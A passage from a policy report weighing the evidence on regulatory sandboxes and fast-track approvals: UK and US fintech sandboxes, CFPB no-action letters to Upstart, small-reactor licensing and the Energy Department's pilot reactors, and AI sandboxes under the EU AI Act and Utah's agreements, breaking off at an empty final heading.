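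The 15% figure is also probably not the increase in total money raised. Companies raised nothing in most quarters, and the researchers used a logarithmic scale that combines those zeros with deals worth millions. If deals became 50% more frequent and stayed the same size, average funding would rise by 50%. Other statistical methods that allow for the zeros also pointed to an increase, and the evidence that funding rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose.

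The increase was largest in the first few quarters and disappeared after about two years. Smaller and younger companies gained most, and participants attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. These results suggest that the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a company, and that case officers gave some companies help they would otherwise have bought from lawyers.

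None of this measures consumer safety. Investors want a product that sells and that the regulator will allow. A lender that earns high fees from borrowers who fall behind could satisfy its investors while making its customers worse off. Cornelli and colleagues said the sandbox was too new for them to evaluate its effects on consumers or financial stability.

### Survival, competition and other countries

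A later version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that entering the sandbox also improved companies' chances of survival and increased their patenting. The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *FCA Regulatory sandbox* cites a 2021 report that 24 of 108 participants had gone out of business. Many start-ups fail anyway, so that number alone can't show whether the sandbox helped or hurt. Survival is also an ambiguous measure of public benefit, because a good trial should sometimes lead a company to abandon its product.

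Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found less evidence that the sandbox helped participants. They matched each sandbox company with another high-growth company that started in the same industry and year. The sandbox companies had more employees and raised money more often, but they did not improve after entering. Their probability of raising money in a quarter was 19.6% before entry and 16.2% afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the FCA mainly selected companies that were already stronger.

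The later study's funding comparison included only 38 sandbox companies, so it could have missed a gain as small as the 3.1 percentage points in the earlier study. The studies are less contradictory than they appear, but they leave doubt about how much participants gained.

Hellmann and colleagues also looked for effects on competition. After a company entered the sandbox, more new companies started in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more companies outside the sandbox raised money after a year. This may be the most important benefit found so far, since it suggests that the sandbox also helped companies that weren't in it. However, the results covered only about 20 industries and were statistically significant in only some of the quarters tested. The FCA may also have chosen participants from industries that were already about to grow.

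Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Funding for fintechs* (2021), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, found that investment in financial technology companies increased after countries introduced sandboxes. Ojeda Plasencia (2023), in a student thesis on European countries, found no significant effect between 2013 and 2021. Countries often introduce a sandbox as part of a wider effort to attract such companies, so the sandbox's own effect is hard to measure.

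### Arizona's sandbox

Arizona opened the first American state sandbox for finance in 2018. It waives more than the British one, because a participant can operate without first getting a state license. A test lasts two years, with up to one more year for a company seeking a license, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Arizona Attorney General's Office. Participants are also exempt from some of the state's financial laws. But lenders cannot exceed the limits on interest and fees that the sandbox law incorporates, and the state's consumer fraud law and applicable federal laws still apply.

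The law limits how many consumers a company can serve. A company that agrees to serve only several hundred may not need much cash or extensive financial records to enter the sandbox. This is a reasonable trade for a small trial, but the trial then reveals less about whether the company could manage a large business.

Arizona's attorney general admitted a payment company to the state's fintech sandbox in October 2018, and two consumer lenders had joined the sandbox by February 2019, according to *Fintech Regulatory Sandboxes* (Caridas, 2019). The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona’s fintech sandbox* reports that 11 of the 13 participants had left by March 2022 and two were active. The Arizona Attorney General’s Office has publicized one success, Verdigris Holdings, which entered in 2019 to develop cheap transaction services for people without bank accounts and became the parent company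 of BrightFi.

A company could leave the sandbox because it obtained a license, gave up its product or closed, so the number of exits does not measure success. Arizona opened the program to products outside finance in 2022 and still accepts applications. *Sandbox Participants*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, lists one company, which started in March 2023. Its test should have ended by March 2026, even with the extra year.

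Arizona could have built a useful operating record from its sandbox. The attorney general's office says it would probably ask lenders for the number of loans, interest rates, late payments and defaults, and that it monitors customers' complaints. With those figures, it could calculate how often borrowers paid late or defaulted. The public list of participants gives only each company's name, start date and product.

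### The states that followed

By August 2022, at least 11 states had created sandboxes, but only three (Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia) had admitted a financial technology company, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022). RealClearPolicy's *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success* (2022) describes several of the programs.

| State | Start | Financial technology participants |
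|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Law took effect in August 2018 | 13 by March 2022 |
| Kentucky | Law passed in March 2019 | None by February 2022 |
| Utah | Law passed in March 2019 | None by February 2022; the state replaced the program that May |
| Nevada | Law signed in June 2019 | None by February 2022 |
| Wyoming | Applications opened in January 2020 | None by November 2021 |
| West Virginia | Law passed in March 2020 | One by February 2022 |

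Supporters blame strict entry rules. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University points out that Wyoming required a physical presence in the state, while Arizona and Hawaii accepted companies from elsewhere. A state sandbox also offers much less than a national one, because it cannot exempt companies from federal law, and a company that wants customers in a neighboring state will usually need that state's permission too.

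Seven of the 11 states allowed reciprocity, so they could recognize each other's participants, according to RealClearPolicy's *States Can Attract More Entrepreneurs by Sharing Sandboxes* (2022). Reciprocity would make a sandbox more valuable to companies, but it is of little use when most of the programs have no participants. With so few participants, the state programs provide almost no evidence about whether lifting license requirements is safe.

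### Upstart's no-action letter

A no-action letter can protect a much larger business than a sandbox can. In September 2017 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first such letter to Upstart, a company whose software helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what price. The software considers information such as an applicant's education and employment in addition to credit history. In 2021 banks used it to make 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB.

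The letter concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Software that isn't given an applicant's race can still disadvantage one racial group if it uses information correlated with race, such as where the applicant studied. While the letter was in force, the CFPB would not charge Upstart with breaking fair-lending law through its underwriting software. PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network* reports that the letter lasted three years and required Upstart to send the CFPB regular data on its lending and compliance.

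In August 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the loans it approved had annual percentage rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose and rates fell for every racial, ethnic and sex group in the comparison. The CFPB said the results showed no disparities that required further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan.

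Those results did not settle the concerns that outside reviewers raised. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform quoted worse terms to hypothetical graduates of a historically Black university than to otherwise identical graduates of New York University. Upstart later agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. It looked for a version that would narrow the gap, but when the review ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart had not agreed on how much accuracy to give up to do so.

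Both sets of findings can be true, because a new model can help every group and still leave a large gap between them. Upstart compared its model with an older way of lending, while Relman Colfax compared Black and white applicants under Upstart's model. Higher approval rates don't show whether the additional borrowers could afford their loans. The letter led to the release of data that Upstart might not otherwise have shared, but the outside reviews were needed to show what the published results had left out.

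### Why the letter ended

The CFPB's second no-action letter to Upstart, issued in November 2020, required the company to report significant changes to its model before making them. In April 2022 Upstart said it wanted to add a large number of variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to study them. Upstart then asked to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire almost immediately. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and ended it on June 8. Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company’s request to end no action letter* (2022) reports that Upstart's stated reason was the need to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change.

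Both sides had a reasonable case. A lender with an outdated model may misjudge who can repay, and a regulator that has promised not to enforce fair-lending law over a model needs to know how the model is changing. Driverless-car companies face a similar problem when they update their software. Upstart gave up its protection to avoid the delay, which suggests that by 2022 it valued the letter less than the freedom to change its model quickly.

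### The CFPB's changes of policy

The CFPB adopted its first policy on no-action letters in 2016. In 2019 it made the letters easier to get and added a sandbox, under which it could approve a product as complying with the law. In 2022, under a new director, it concluded that these programs had been ineffective and let both policies expire. It issued new policies on letters and sandbox approvals in January 2025.

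One of the CFPB's sandbox approvals went to Payactiv, which gives workers part of their wages before payday. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reports that 96 organizations and individuals had criticized the approval and urged the CFPB to regulate such products as credit. The CFPB ended the approval in June 2022 at Payactiv's request, after warning the company about public statements that wrongly suggested the CFPB had endorsed it.

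These reversals limit the certainty that early relief can offer investors, who cannot rely for long on a letter that a new director may not renew. But a regulator could withdraw Upstart's and Payactiv's relief within weeks, while Congress has kept the cap on nuclear liability for almost 70 years.

### Favored companies

A company in the British sandbox gets a case officer, a tailored licensing process and publicity. A rival outside it may have to pay lawyers to answer the questions a case officer would. *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article, treats this advantage as a problem of regulatory privilege. Hester Peirce, a member of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission who favors a permissive approach, has also warned that a regulator running a sandbox could become a gatekeeper and slow innovation.

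The FCA's sandbox is open to companies of every size, and Hellmann and colleagues' results suggest that companies outside it benefited too. But the FCA accepts only one applicant in ten, so the objection that the sandbox is unfair to competitors still has some merit. Regulators could reduce the unfairness by publishing their decisions on each legal question, so that competitors could rely on them too. The FCA keeps companies' proposals confidential, which protects their ideas but makes it harder to publish these decisions.

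### Regulators promoting their own programs

The FCA designs the sandbox, selects the participants and reports on their success. Its promotional report, *10 Year Anniversary*, says an independent study found that sandbox companies were 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers and raised 15% more. The report does not mention alongside those figures that another study found no improvement after companies entered the sandbox. In Arizona, the attorney general proposed the sandbox law, runs the program and enforces consumer protection law against participants. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over nuclear power.

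The practical case for putting the regulator in charge is that it has the legal knowledge companies need and can learn about new products before they reach millions of people. The FCA also publishes its refusals, which makes its program easier to judge than most. But an outside evaluator with access to complaints and customer outcomes could test the regulator's claims much better than researchers who have only funding data.

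### Implied endorsement

Customers may take admission to a sandbox as a sign that a product is safe. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, which describes a newer program for testing AI, states that taking part does not indicate approval or endorsement. When the CFPB ended Upstart's no-action letter, it warned that the public might misunderstand what the letter meant, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no action letter* (2022).

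Disclaimers may not be enough, because the main benefit that Cornelli and colleagues found seems to depend on investors treating admission as a mark of quality. An investor can reasonably conclude from admission that the FCA has examined a company's plans and that the company is more likely to get a license. A customer who concludes that the product will not lose money is assuming much more, and is usually less able to check.

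### Competition to relax the rules

Consumer groups fear that states will weaken consumer protections to compete for companies. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Relaxed Rules Attract Entrepreneurs to State Sandboxes* (2021) reports their concern that looser licensing could expose people to abusive products such as high-interest loans. They often quote Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief financial regulator, who said, "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." Reciprocity between states could make the problem worse, since a company might gain admission in the most lenient state and then serve customers in the others.

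The feared competition between states has so far led to little relaxed lending, because hardly any companies have enrolled. Pew found that in June 2021 there were no participants in the four states that accepted applications that year. Arizona also kept its interest limits, which address the most obvious danger. But states that want more participants are under pressure to loosen their entry rules, as the Mercatus Center and other supporters recommend. Dropping a residency requirement does little harm to customers, but lowering the standards for capital or compensation would leave them with less protection if a test went wrong.

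## Small reactors and the faster routes to approval

A company in a financial sandbox can try out its product on a limited number of customers before it gets a full license. In 2025 the Department of Energy began offering reactor developers a similar arrangement, which lets them build and run a test reactor under the department's authority without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Five of these reactors had started a chain reaction by August 2026. The NRC has also been rewriting its rules to license commercial reactors faster.

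A small modular reactor produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, roughly a third as much as a typical large reactor, and developers hope to make most of its parts in a factory. Microreactors produce much less, often a few megawatts. "Advanced" is a looser label for designs that use a coolant other than ordinary water, such as helium or molten salt, or that can cool themselves without pumps.

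The main safety argument for small reactors is that they are easier to cool after shutdown. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, which melted fuel at Three Mile Island and Fukushima when cooling failed. A smaller core produces less of this heat, so natural circulation may be enough to carry it away. It also contains less radioactive material that could escape.

### Rules that assumed a large water-cooled plant

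Until 2026, a commercial reactor developer had to use one of two sets of licensing rules, Part 50 (1956) or Part 52 (1989). Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that both suit the large water-cooled plants now operating but do not neatly fit many newer designs. A developer with an unusual design had to ask for an exemption from each requirement that did not fit.

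The Oregon company NuScale ran into this problem with control-room staffing. It designed a plant with up to 12 reactors of 50 megawatts each, sitting partly underwater in a shared pool. The staffing rule did not provide for running more than two reactors from one control room, and it required a licensed operator at the controls of each fueled reactor, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023).

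NuScale proposed six operators for all 12 reactors. In an accident, the pool would absorb the reactors' heat, and the plant would not need emergency diesel generators or pumps to inject cooling water, so the crew would have less to do. Automation would also keep the workload manageable, although NRC staff noted that it could create new types of error. The NRC accepted the proposal and wrote it into the design's certification so that future owners would not have to request the exemption.

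NuScale later sought approval for a crew of three without a shift technical advisor, the engineer who helps operators assess an accident. That position was introduced in the reforms after Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's summary, NuScale cited better control-room displays, less reliance on operators' actions and higher qualifications for supervisors. A simulator can show whether three people can handle the accidents engineers have anticipated, but it is less useful for accidents they haven't.

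Another exemption had a firmer basis. Water-cooled plants have to leak-test the whole containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping. NuScale's containment is a steel pressure vessel. The builder tests it with water at full design pressure, and inspectors can examine all of it, inside and out. The NRC agreed that these checks, with regular tests of the seals and valves, would serve the same purpose.

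The same certification left three safety questions open because the NRC did not have enough information. One concerned the tubes in which NuScale's reactors make steam. NuScale first told the NRC that a device at the entrance to each tube would prevent certain oscillations in the flow, but in later versions of its application it said only that the device would reduce them. It had tested the device with water flowing forward, but not with oscillating or reversed flow. The design is simpler and has fewer pumps, but it still needs such tests because a broken device could damage several tubes and interfere with the natural circulation that cools the core.

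### The size of the emergency zone

Officials plan how to protect everyone within 10 miles of a conventional plant from an accidental release. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative in which an applicant calculates how far away people could receive a dose of more than 1 rem in the four days after a release, and whether they would need protection so quickly that it must be planned in advance. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Provides Emergency Preparedness Flexibility for SMRs and Advanced Reactors* (2023), the NRC considered fixed standards appropriate for large reactors, whose risks it understands well, but not for small designs that differ greatly from one another. Water-cooled reactors that produce more than 1,000 megawatts of heat must still use the older rules.

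The developer X-energy expects a planning zone of 400 meters for a plant it has designed for a Dow chemical site in Texas. That would reduce the planning area from about 800 square kilometers to half a square kilometer. The reactors use fuel particles with coatings that should trap radioactive material even at very high temperatures, so an accident should release little of it. This is a good reason for a smaller zone if the coatings perform as expected, but the calculation depends on the quality of the fuel and on whether engineers have considered the right accidents. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Rulemaking* also requires applicants to analyze hazards at neighboring facilities that could disrupt the emergency plan, which is important at a chemical site.

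### From the 2019 act to Part 53

Congress and President Trump have tried to replace this case-by-case process with rules that suit more designs.

| Measure | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (2019) | The NRC must write licensing rules for all types of reactor by the end of 2027 | In force; the NRC met the requirement with Part 53 |
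| ADVANCE Act (2024) | Lower fees for advanced reactor applicants, faster reviews, and a new mission statement for the NRC | In force; the NRC has cut the fees and changed its mission statement |
| Executive Order 14300 (May 2025) | The NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months and rewrite its regulations | Partly carried out; some major rules are final and others were still proposals this fall |
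| Executive order on reactor testing (May 2025) | The Energy Department must approve at least three test reactors, with a July 2026 goal for chain reactions | The department met the goal |
| Part 53 (2026) | An optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor | In effect since April 29, 2026 |

Part 53 sets safety goals and lets each applicant use a risk analysis to show how its design meets them. The NRC (2026) says applicants using Part 53 will no longer need exemptions from requirements based on water-cooled reactors. The old rules remain available, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

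Like the FAA's general rule for small drones, Part 53 applies the same terms to every company and was open to public comment. It also puts more weight on the applicant's own risk estimates. For a new design, those estimates depend on engineering models because there are few past failures to count.

The executive order went further by telling the NRC to revise nearly all of its regulations. According to the American Institute of Physics, speakers at a meeting on the order discussed 28 rules and expected final versions in November 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one 553-page proposal. Separate licensing rules for microreactors were also still a proposal in October.

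In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel that Congress established to review reactor safety. The committee will concentrate on significant safety issues and "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It should still review the first plant of a new type, but it may review less of the later ones, when operators have begun to find problems that the first review missed.

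### The Energy Department's pilot program

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the Energy Department can authorize reactors for research, development and demonstration. The department had previously used this power for a handful of reactors on government property. In August 2025 it chose 11 private projects for its Reactor Pilot Program, which used the same power to offer companies quick approval but no funding.

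The goal was for three reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 and Deployable Energy's Unity reached criticality in June. Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed early on July 4, eight months after the company broke ground. In August, Oklo's Groves reactor became the fifth.

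Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo-X reached criticality in zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction produces almost no heat. Such a test shows that the fuel and controls behave as the physics calculations predicted, but not whether the cooling system can handle the heat produced at full power or the heat that remains after a shutdown.

Companies must pass several stages of safety review before they can load fuel. They prepare a preliminary safety analysis and complete the design, and the department then checks that the reactor and its staff are ready. World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reports that Oklo's Groves reactor passed this readiness review in July. The department did not clear it for unrestricted operation until November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

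In *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that about 30 of the department's experts, and around a dozen on loan from the NRC, were reviewing the designs in early 2026. Each applicant also had a "concierge team" to speed up its application, and the team's members reported directly to the energy secretary. This arrangement could put pressure on the reviewers, since the secretary had a public deadline to meet.

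### What the department removed from its rules

The department rewrote its safety requirements for the program without telling the public. It could do this because the requirements were internal orders, which it may change without public comment. It gave the new versions to the companies, and NPR obtained copies in January 2026. By NPR's count, they were 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of about two-thirds. The security requirements went from more than 500 pages to 23.

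Cutting repetitive rules need not reduce safety, but some of these cuts changed what companies have to do. The department removed the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they were already below the legal limit. It also stopped requiring a designated engineer for each critical safety system. Companies had been required to protect the environment, but the new rules let them consider doing so where practical.

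In February the department also created an exclusion from full environmental review that companies can request for individual reactors. Such reviews typically included a public assessment of what an accident might do. Later that month, NPR reported that the department had published the new orders, in *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), carried by Michigan Public. The department said it had modernized its process while maintaining safety and security.

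### The critics and the argument from small cores

Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until President Trump fired him in 2025, told Brumfiel that relaxing standards in secret would not build the public trust that nuclear power needs. He also doubted that the cuts would simplify reviews, because detailed rules had told companies how to comply. Kathryn Huff, a nuclear engineer who ran the department's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, wanted public discussion of the weaker environmental rules, but she agreed that the dose requirement was worth reconsidering, since people had often applied it too strictly.

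Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects to the substance as well as the secrecy. He argues that any reactor, however small or safe on paper, can have a severe accident, and that untested designs therefore need more review than familiar ones.

The department replies that the reactors' safety features, fuel and limited radioactive contents would keep the consequences of an accident small. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, thinks the exclusion from environmental review is appropriate for some of them. He notes in Michigan Public's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) that the department's earlier reactors have not had significant environmental effects.

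The department's argument is very strong for zero-power tests, because a reactor that has produced almost no power contains very little of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous. The argument is weaker once a reactor runs at power, though a small reactor still contains less of that material than a large one. One of NuScale's certified reactors produces about a twentieth as much heat as a large reactor and would contain a similarly small share of the material.

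Antares and Aalo ran their tests at Idaho National Laboratory, a large federal site whose location gives some protection. But Groves is near Lockhart, Texas, and was the first pilot reactor to reach criticality on private land (Patel, 2026, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*). A small core also does little to justify weaker security, because several of the new designs use uranium enriched to higher levels, which Lyman considers a target for theft.

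### NuScale's lost customer

NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016 and received it in early 2023. By then, a group of towns and other public utilities, mostly in Utah, planned to build six of its reactors in Idaho. In November 2023 the two sides canceled the project because too few utilities had agreed to buy the power. The expected price of that power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even with federal subsidies, and the estimated cost of the plant had reached $9.3 billion.

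The NRC had approved NuScale's design, so the project was not stopped by a refusal. Regulation still added time and expense. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million developing its application. The customer also wanted 77-megawatt reactors instead of the certified 50-megawatt ones, which required another NRC review, according to SNEPC's *NRC Moves to Issue Final Design Certification for NuScale Nuclear Module*.

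That $500 million was about 5% of the first plant's estimated cost, and NuScale could have spread it over later plants. But safety requirements also affect how much steel, concrete and testing a plant needs, so the application is only part of the cost of regulation. Rising material prices and higher interest rates were the more immediate causes of the increase. Faster licensing would have reduced the exposure to both, but probably not enough to make the power cheap.

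### Oklo's refusal and later approval

Oklo, a California company, applied in 2020 to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora in Idaho. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, saying that Oklo had repeatedly failed to supply enough information about possible accidents and which equipment was essential to safety. The NRC had not found the reactor unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again.

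Oklo's case is poor evidence that old rules block good designs. Under almost any set of rules, including Part 53, a reviewer would need to know how a new reactor could fail. An NRC with more experience of small reactors might have explained its expectations better, but the company still had to provide the analysis.

Groves shows how quickly a company can build a reactor when the approval process is short. It reached criticality less than a year after groundbreaking, while the NRC spent nearly two years on the Aurora application before refusing it in 2022. The success of Groves does not show that the refusal was wrong, because Groves is a test reactor for Oklo's work on medical and industrial isotopes, whereas Aurora is a fast reactor for selling power, with different physics.

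### Projects with permits

Unusual designs have also won permits under the old rules. In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power a permit to build Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt, in Tennessee. That was before the ADVANCE Act, the executive orders and Part 53.

Long Mott, the Texas project with the 400-meter emergency zone, received its construction permit in November 2026, less than 20 months after Dow's subsidiary applied. It was the third permit for an advanced reactor that year, according to *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility* (gHale, 2026). The subsidiary had applied more than a year before Part 53 took effect. X-energy's chief executive partly credited the quick decision to reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years, so the earlier laws may have helped even without the new licensing rules.

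Dow has not yet decided whether to build the plant. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and that the reactors could start in the early 2030s. The reactors will need a separate operating license before they can start. Edward Stones, a Dow executive, said the decision would depend on whether the project was competitive, ready to build and affordable.

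For NuScale and Dow, the price of the power appears to have been a bigger obstacle than permission to build. These cases leave out companies that never applied because they expected a long and expensive review, and nobody knows how many there were. Lengthy approval does seem to have held back small test reactors, since several companies in the pilot program built one within about a year of getting a faster route. It is not yet clear whether any of them can sell electricity at a price customers will pay.

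### What the first reactors can add to the record

Test reactors can provide useful information within one to three years if they run regularly. Oklo plans to use Groves to train staff, check its physics models and test the reliability of the machinery that moves the control rods. Other reactors could provide data on unplanned shutdowns, workers' radiation doses and construction costs.

Clean records from the five pilot reactors or Long Mott's four would not show that severe accidents are rare. If the pilot reactors all ran for three years without a severe accident, their 15 reactor-years would, by the failure-free formula, rule out only accident rates above about one in five per reactor-year. Long Mott's reactors would be a better sample because they share a design, but they would not accumulate 40 reactor-years until the early 2040s. Even then, a clean record would rule out only rates above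 about one in 13 per reactor-year.

The pilot program's rules may also make its operating record less complete. According to Brumfiel, the new orders reduced record-keeping requirements and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. A fall in investigations could therefore reflect the higher threshold rather than safer operation. Detailed records on a few small reactors would have cost the companies little, and they are among the main things the public can gain from letting the reactors run early.

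In October 2026, the NRC adopted a rule that lets a company applying for a commercial license rely on an earlier authorization from the Energy Department or the military. The applicant must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and must still meet the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Under the executive order behind the rule, as the NRC describes it, reviewers should not revisit risks that the Energy Department or the military has already addressed.

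The weight an authorization deserves depends on what the test covered. A zero-power test can support a company's physics calculations, but the NRC would need other evidence that the commercial version can cool itself after an accident. Patel (2026) reports in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* that Antares is already seeking the department's approval for a reactor that generates electricity. Running that reactor at power would provide evidence about cooling that the Mark-0 test could not.

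## AI sandboxes already in law in Europe, Utah and Texas

The Energy Department let reactor companies run test reactors before they had a commercial license. The European Union, Utah and Texas have passed laws creating AI sandboxes, which do something similar for software. The EU protects participants from fines, Utah waives particular rules for a named product, and Texas can suspend state licensing requirements. Utah has made at least seven agreements, but the most detailed public results cover only five months of one product.

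### What the AI Act excuses

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 57 requires every member country to set up at least one sandbox, where a company can develop and test a system before selling it. The company agrees on a plan with the national authority, which supervises the work and advises on how to comply. According to the law firm CMS, tests can take place in real-world conditions where appropriate.

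Participants still have to work toward meeting the Act's requirements. If they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine them for infringing the Act during the test. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the regulator responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and gave guidance. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to other people. The authority can suspend or end a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

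The conditions of this safe harbor are sensible because a company is protected only if it follows the regulator's advice. If that advice turns out to be wrong, an injured person can still sue.

When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can use the report as evidence of compliance, and the bodies that assess high-risk systems must count it in the company's favor. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, so a company can keep embarrassing results private. National authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons from their sandboxes.

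Under Article 58, small companies generally take part for free, and applicants should get a decision within three months. Article 59 comes closest to lifting a rule, since it lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. They can do this only for certain public-interest projects, such as detecting disease, and must keep the data isolated and delete it afterward. Article 60 lets companies test some high-risk systems in the real world outside a sandbox for six months, with one possible six-month extension. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent from the people involved.

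### The missed deadline and Spain's pilot

Each EU country was supposed to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service from a year before that deadline. Only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. The European Commission had published but not adopted draft rules for running sandboxes, so countries were designing their own.

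The EU then moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported the change on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The Commission's AI Office will also run an EU-level sandbox from 2028.

The same amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products. Until then, a sandbox's protection from fines does little for most of the companies it was meant for, because they cannot yet break those rules. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will give companies only four months to use it before the first of these rules take effect.

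Spain created its sandbox by decree in 2023 to let companies practice complying with a law that was still a draft. It has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published compliance guides that draw on the pilot. The guides should help companies prepare for 2027, but they do not measure how often the systems harmed anyone. The pilot gave participants little if any regulatory relief, because the requirements they were trying to meet did not yet bind them.

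### Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company whose product conflicts with a state rule can ask the office for a "regulatory mitigation" agreement. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that such an agreement can include restitution to users, time to correct a violation, and special terms for civil fines. It can also temporarily suspend a rule. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement.

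An agreement covers one product for up to 12 months, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it can grant up to two one-year extensions. The office cannot permanently change a rule, and it says the main purpose of these agreements is to gather evidence about whether the rule should change.

The office's first agreements were with ElizaChat, whose mental-health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose certain dental conditions. Little is public about what happened to ElizaChat's users. In 2025, with the office's support, Utah passed a law that limits what mental-health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are chatbots. The law came so soon after the 2024 ElizaChat agreement that it probably drew little on evidence from students using the app.

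### The prescription renewal contract

The agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, is much better documented. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software compares the label with a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

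The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft. Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorize prescription renewals. Doctronic also did not have to create medical records for patients, though telehealth providers normally must. Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still applied, and patients kept their right to sue.

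The contract also protects doctors. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the office calls an "accountable practitioner". But under the original contract, the division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorized, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the state gave up some of its power to discipline the doctor.

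Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its software approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm to patients. A final report, due within 30 days of the agreement's end, must cover injuries and lawsuits. The reports must therefore show both the harm and how much the software was used, while many of the FAA's drone records did not show both. But Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about. A patient who becomes ill after a mistaken renewal may go to a hospital and never tell the company.

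Doctors were to check renewals for the first 250 patients before they were sent to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterward. Doctronic would then have doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If none of the first 250 patients came to harm, the failure-free formula would rule out only harm rates above about one in 83. If none of the 1,250 did, the limit would be about one in 417. Checking 1,250 patients' renewals is enough to expose a badly designed system, but not to show that serious mistakes are rare.

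### What five months of renewals showed

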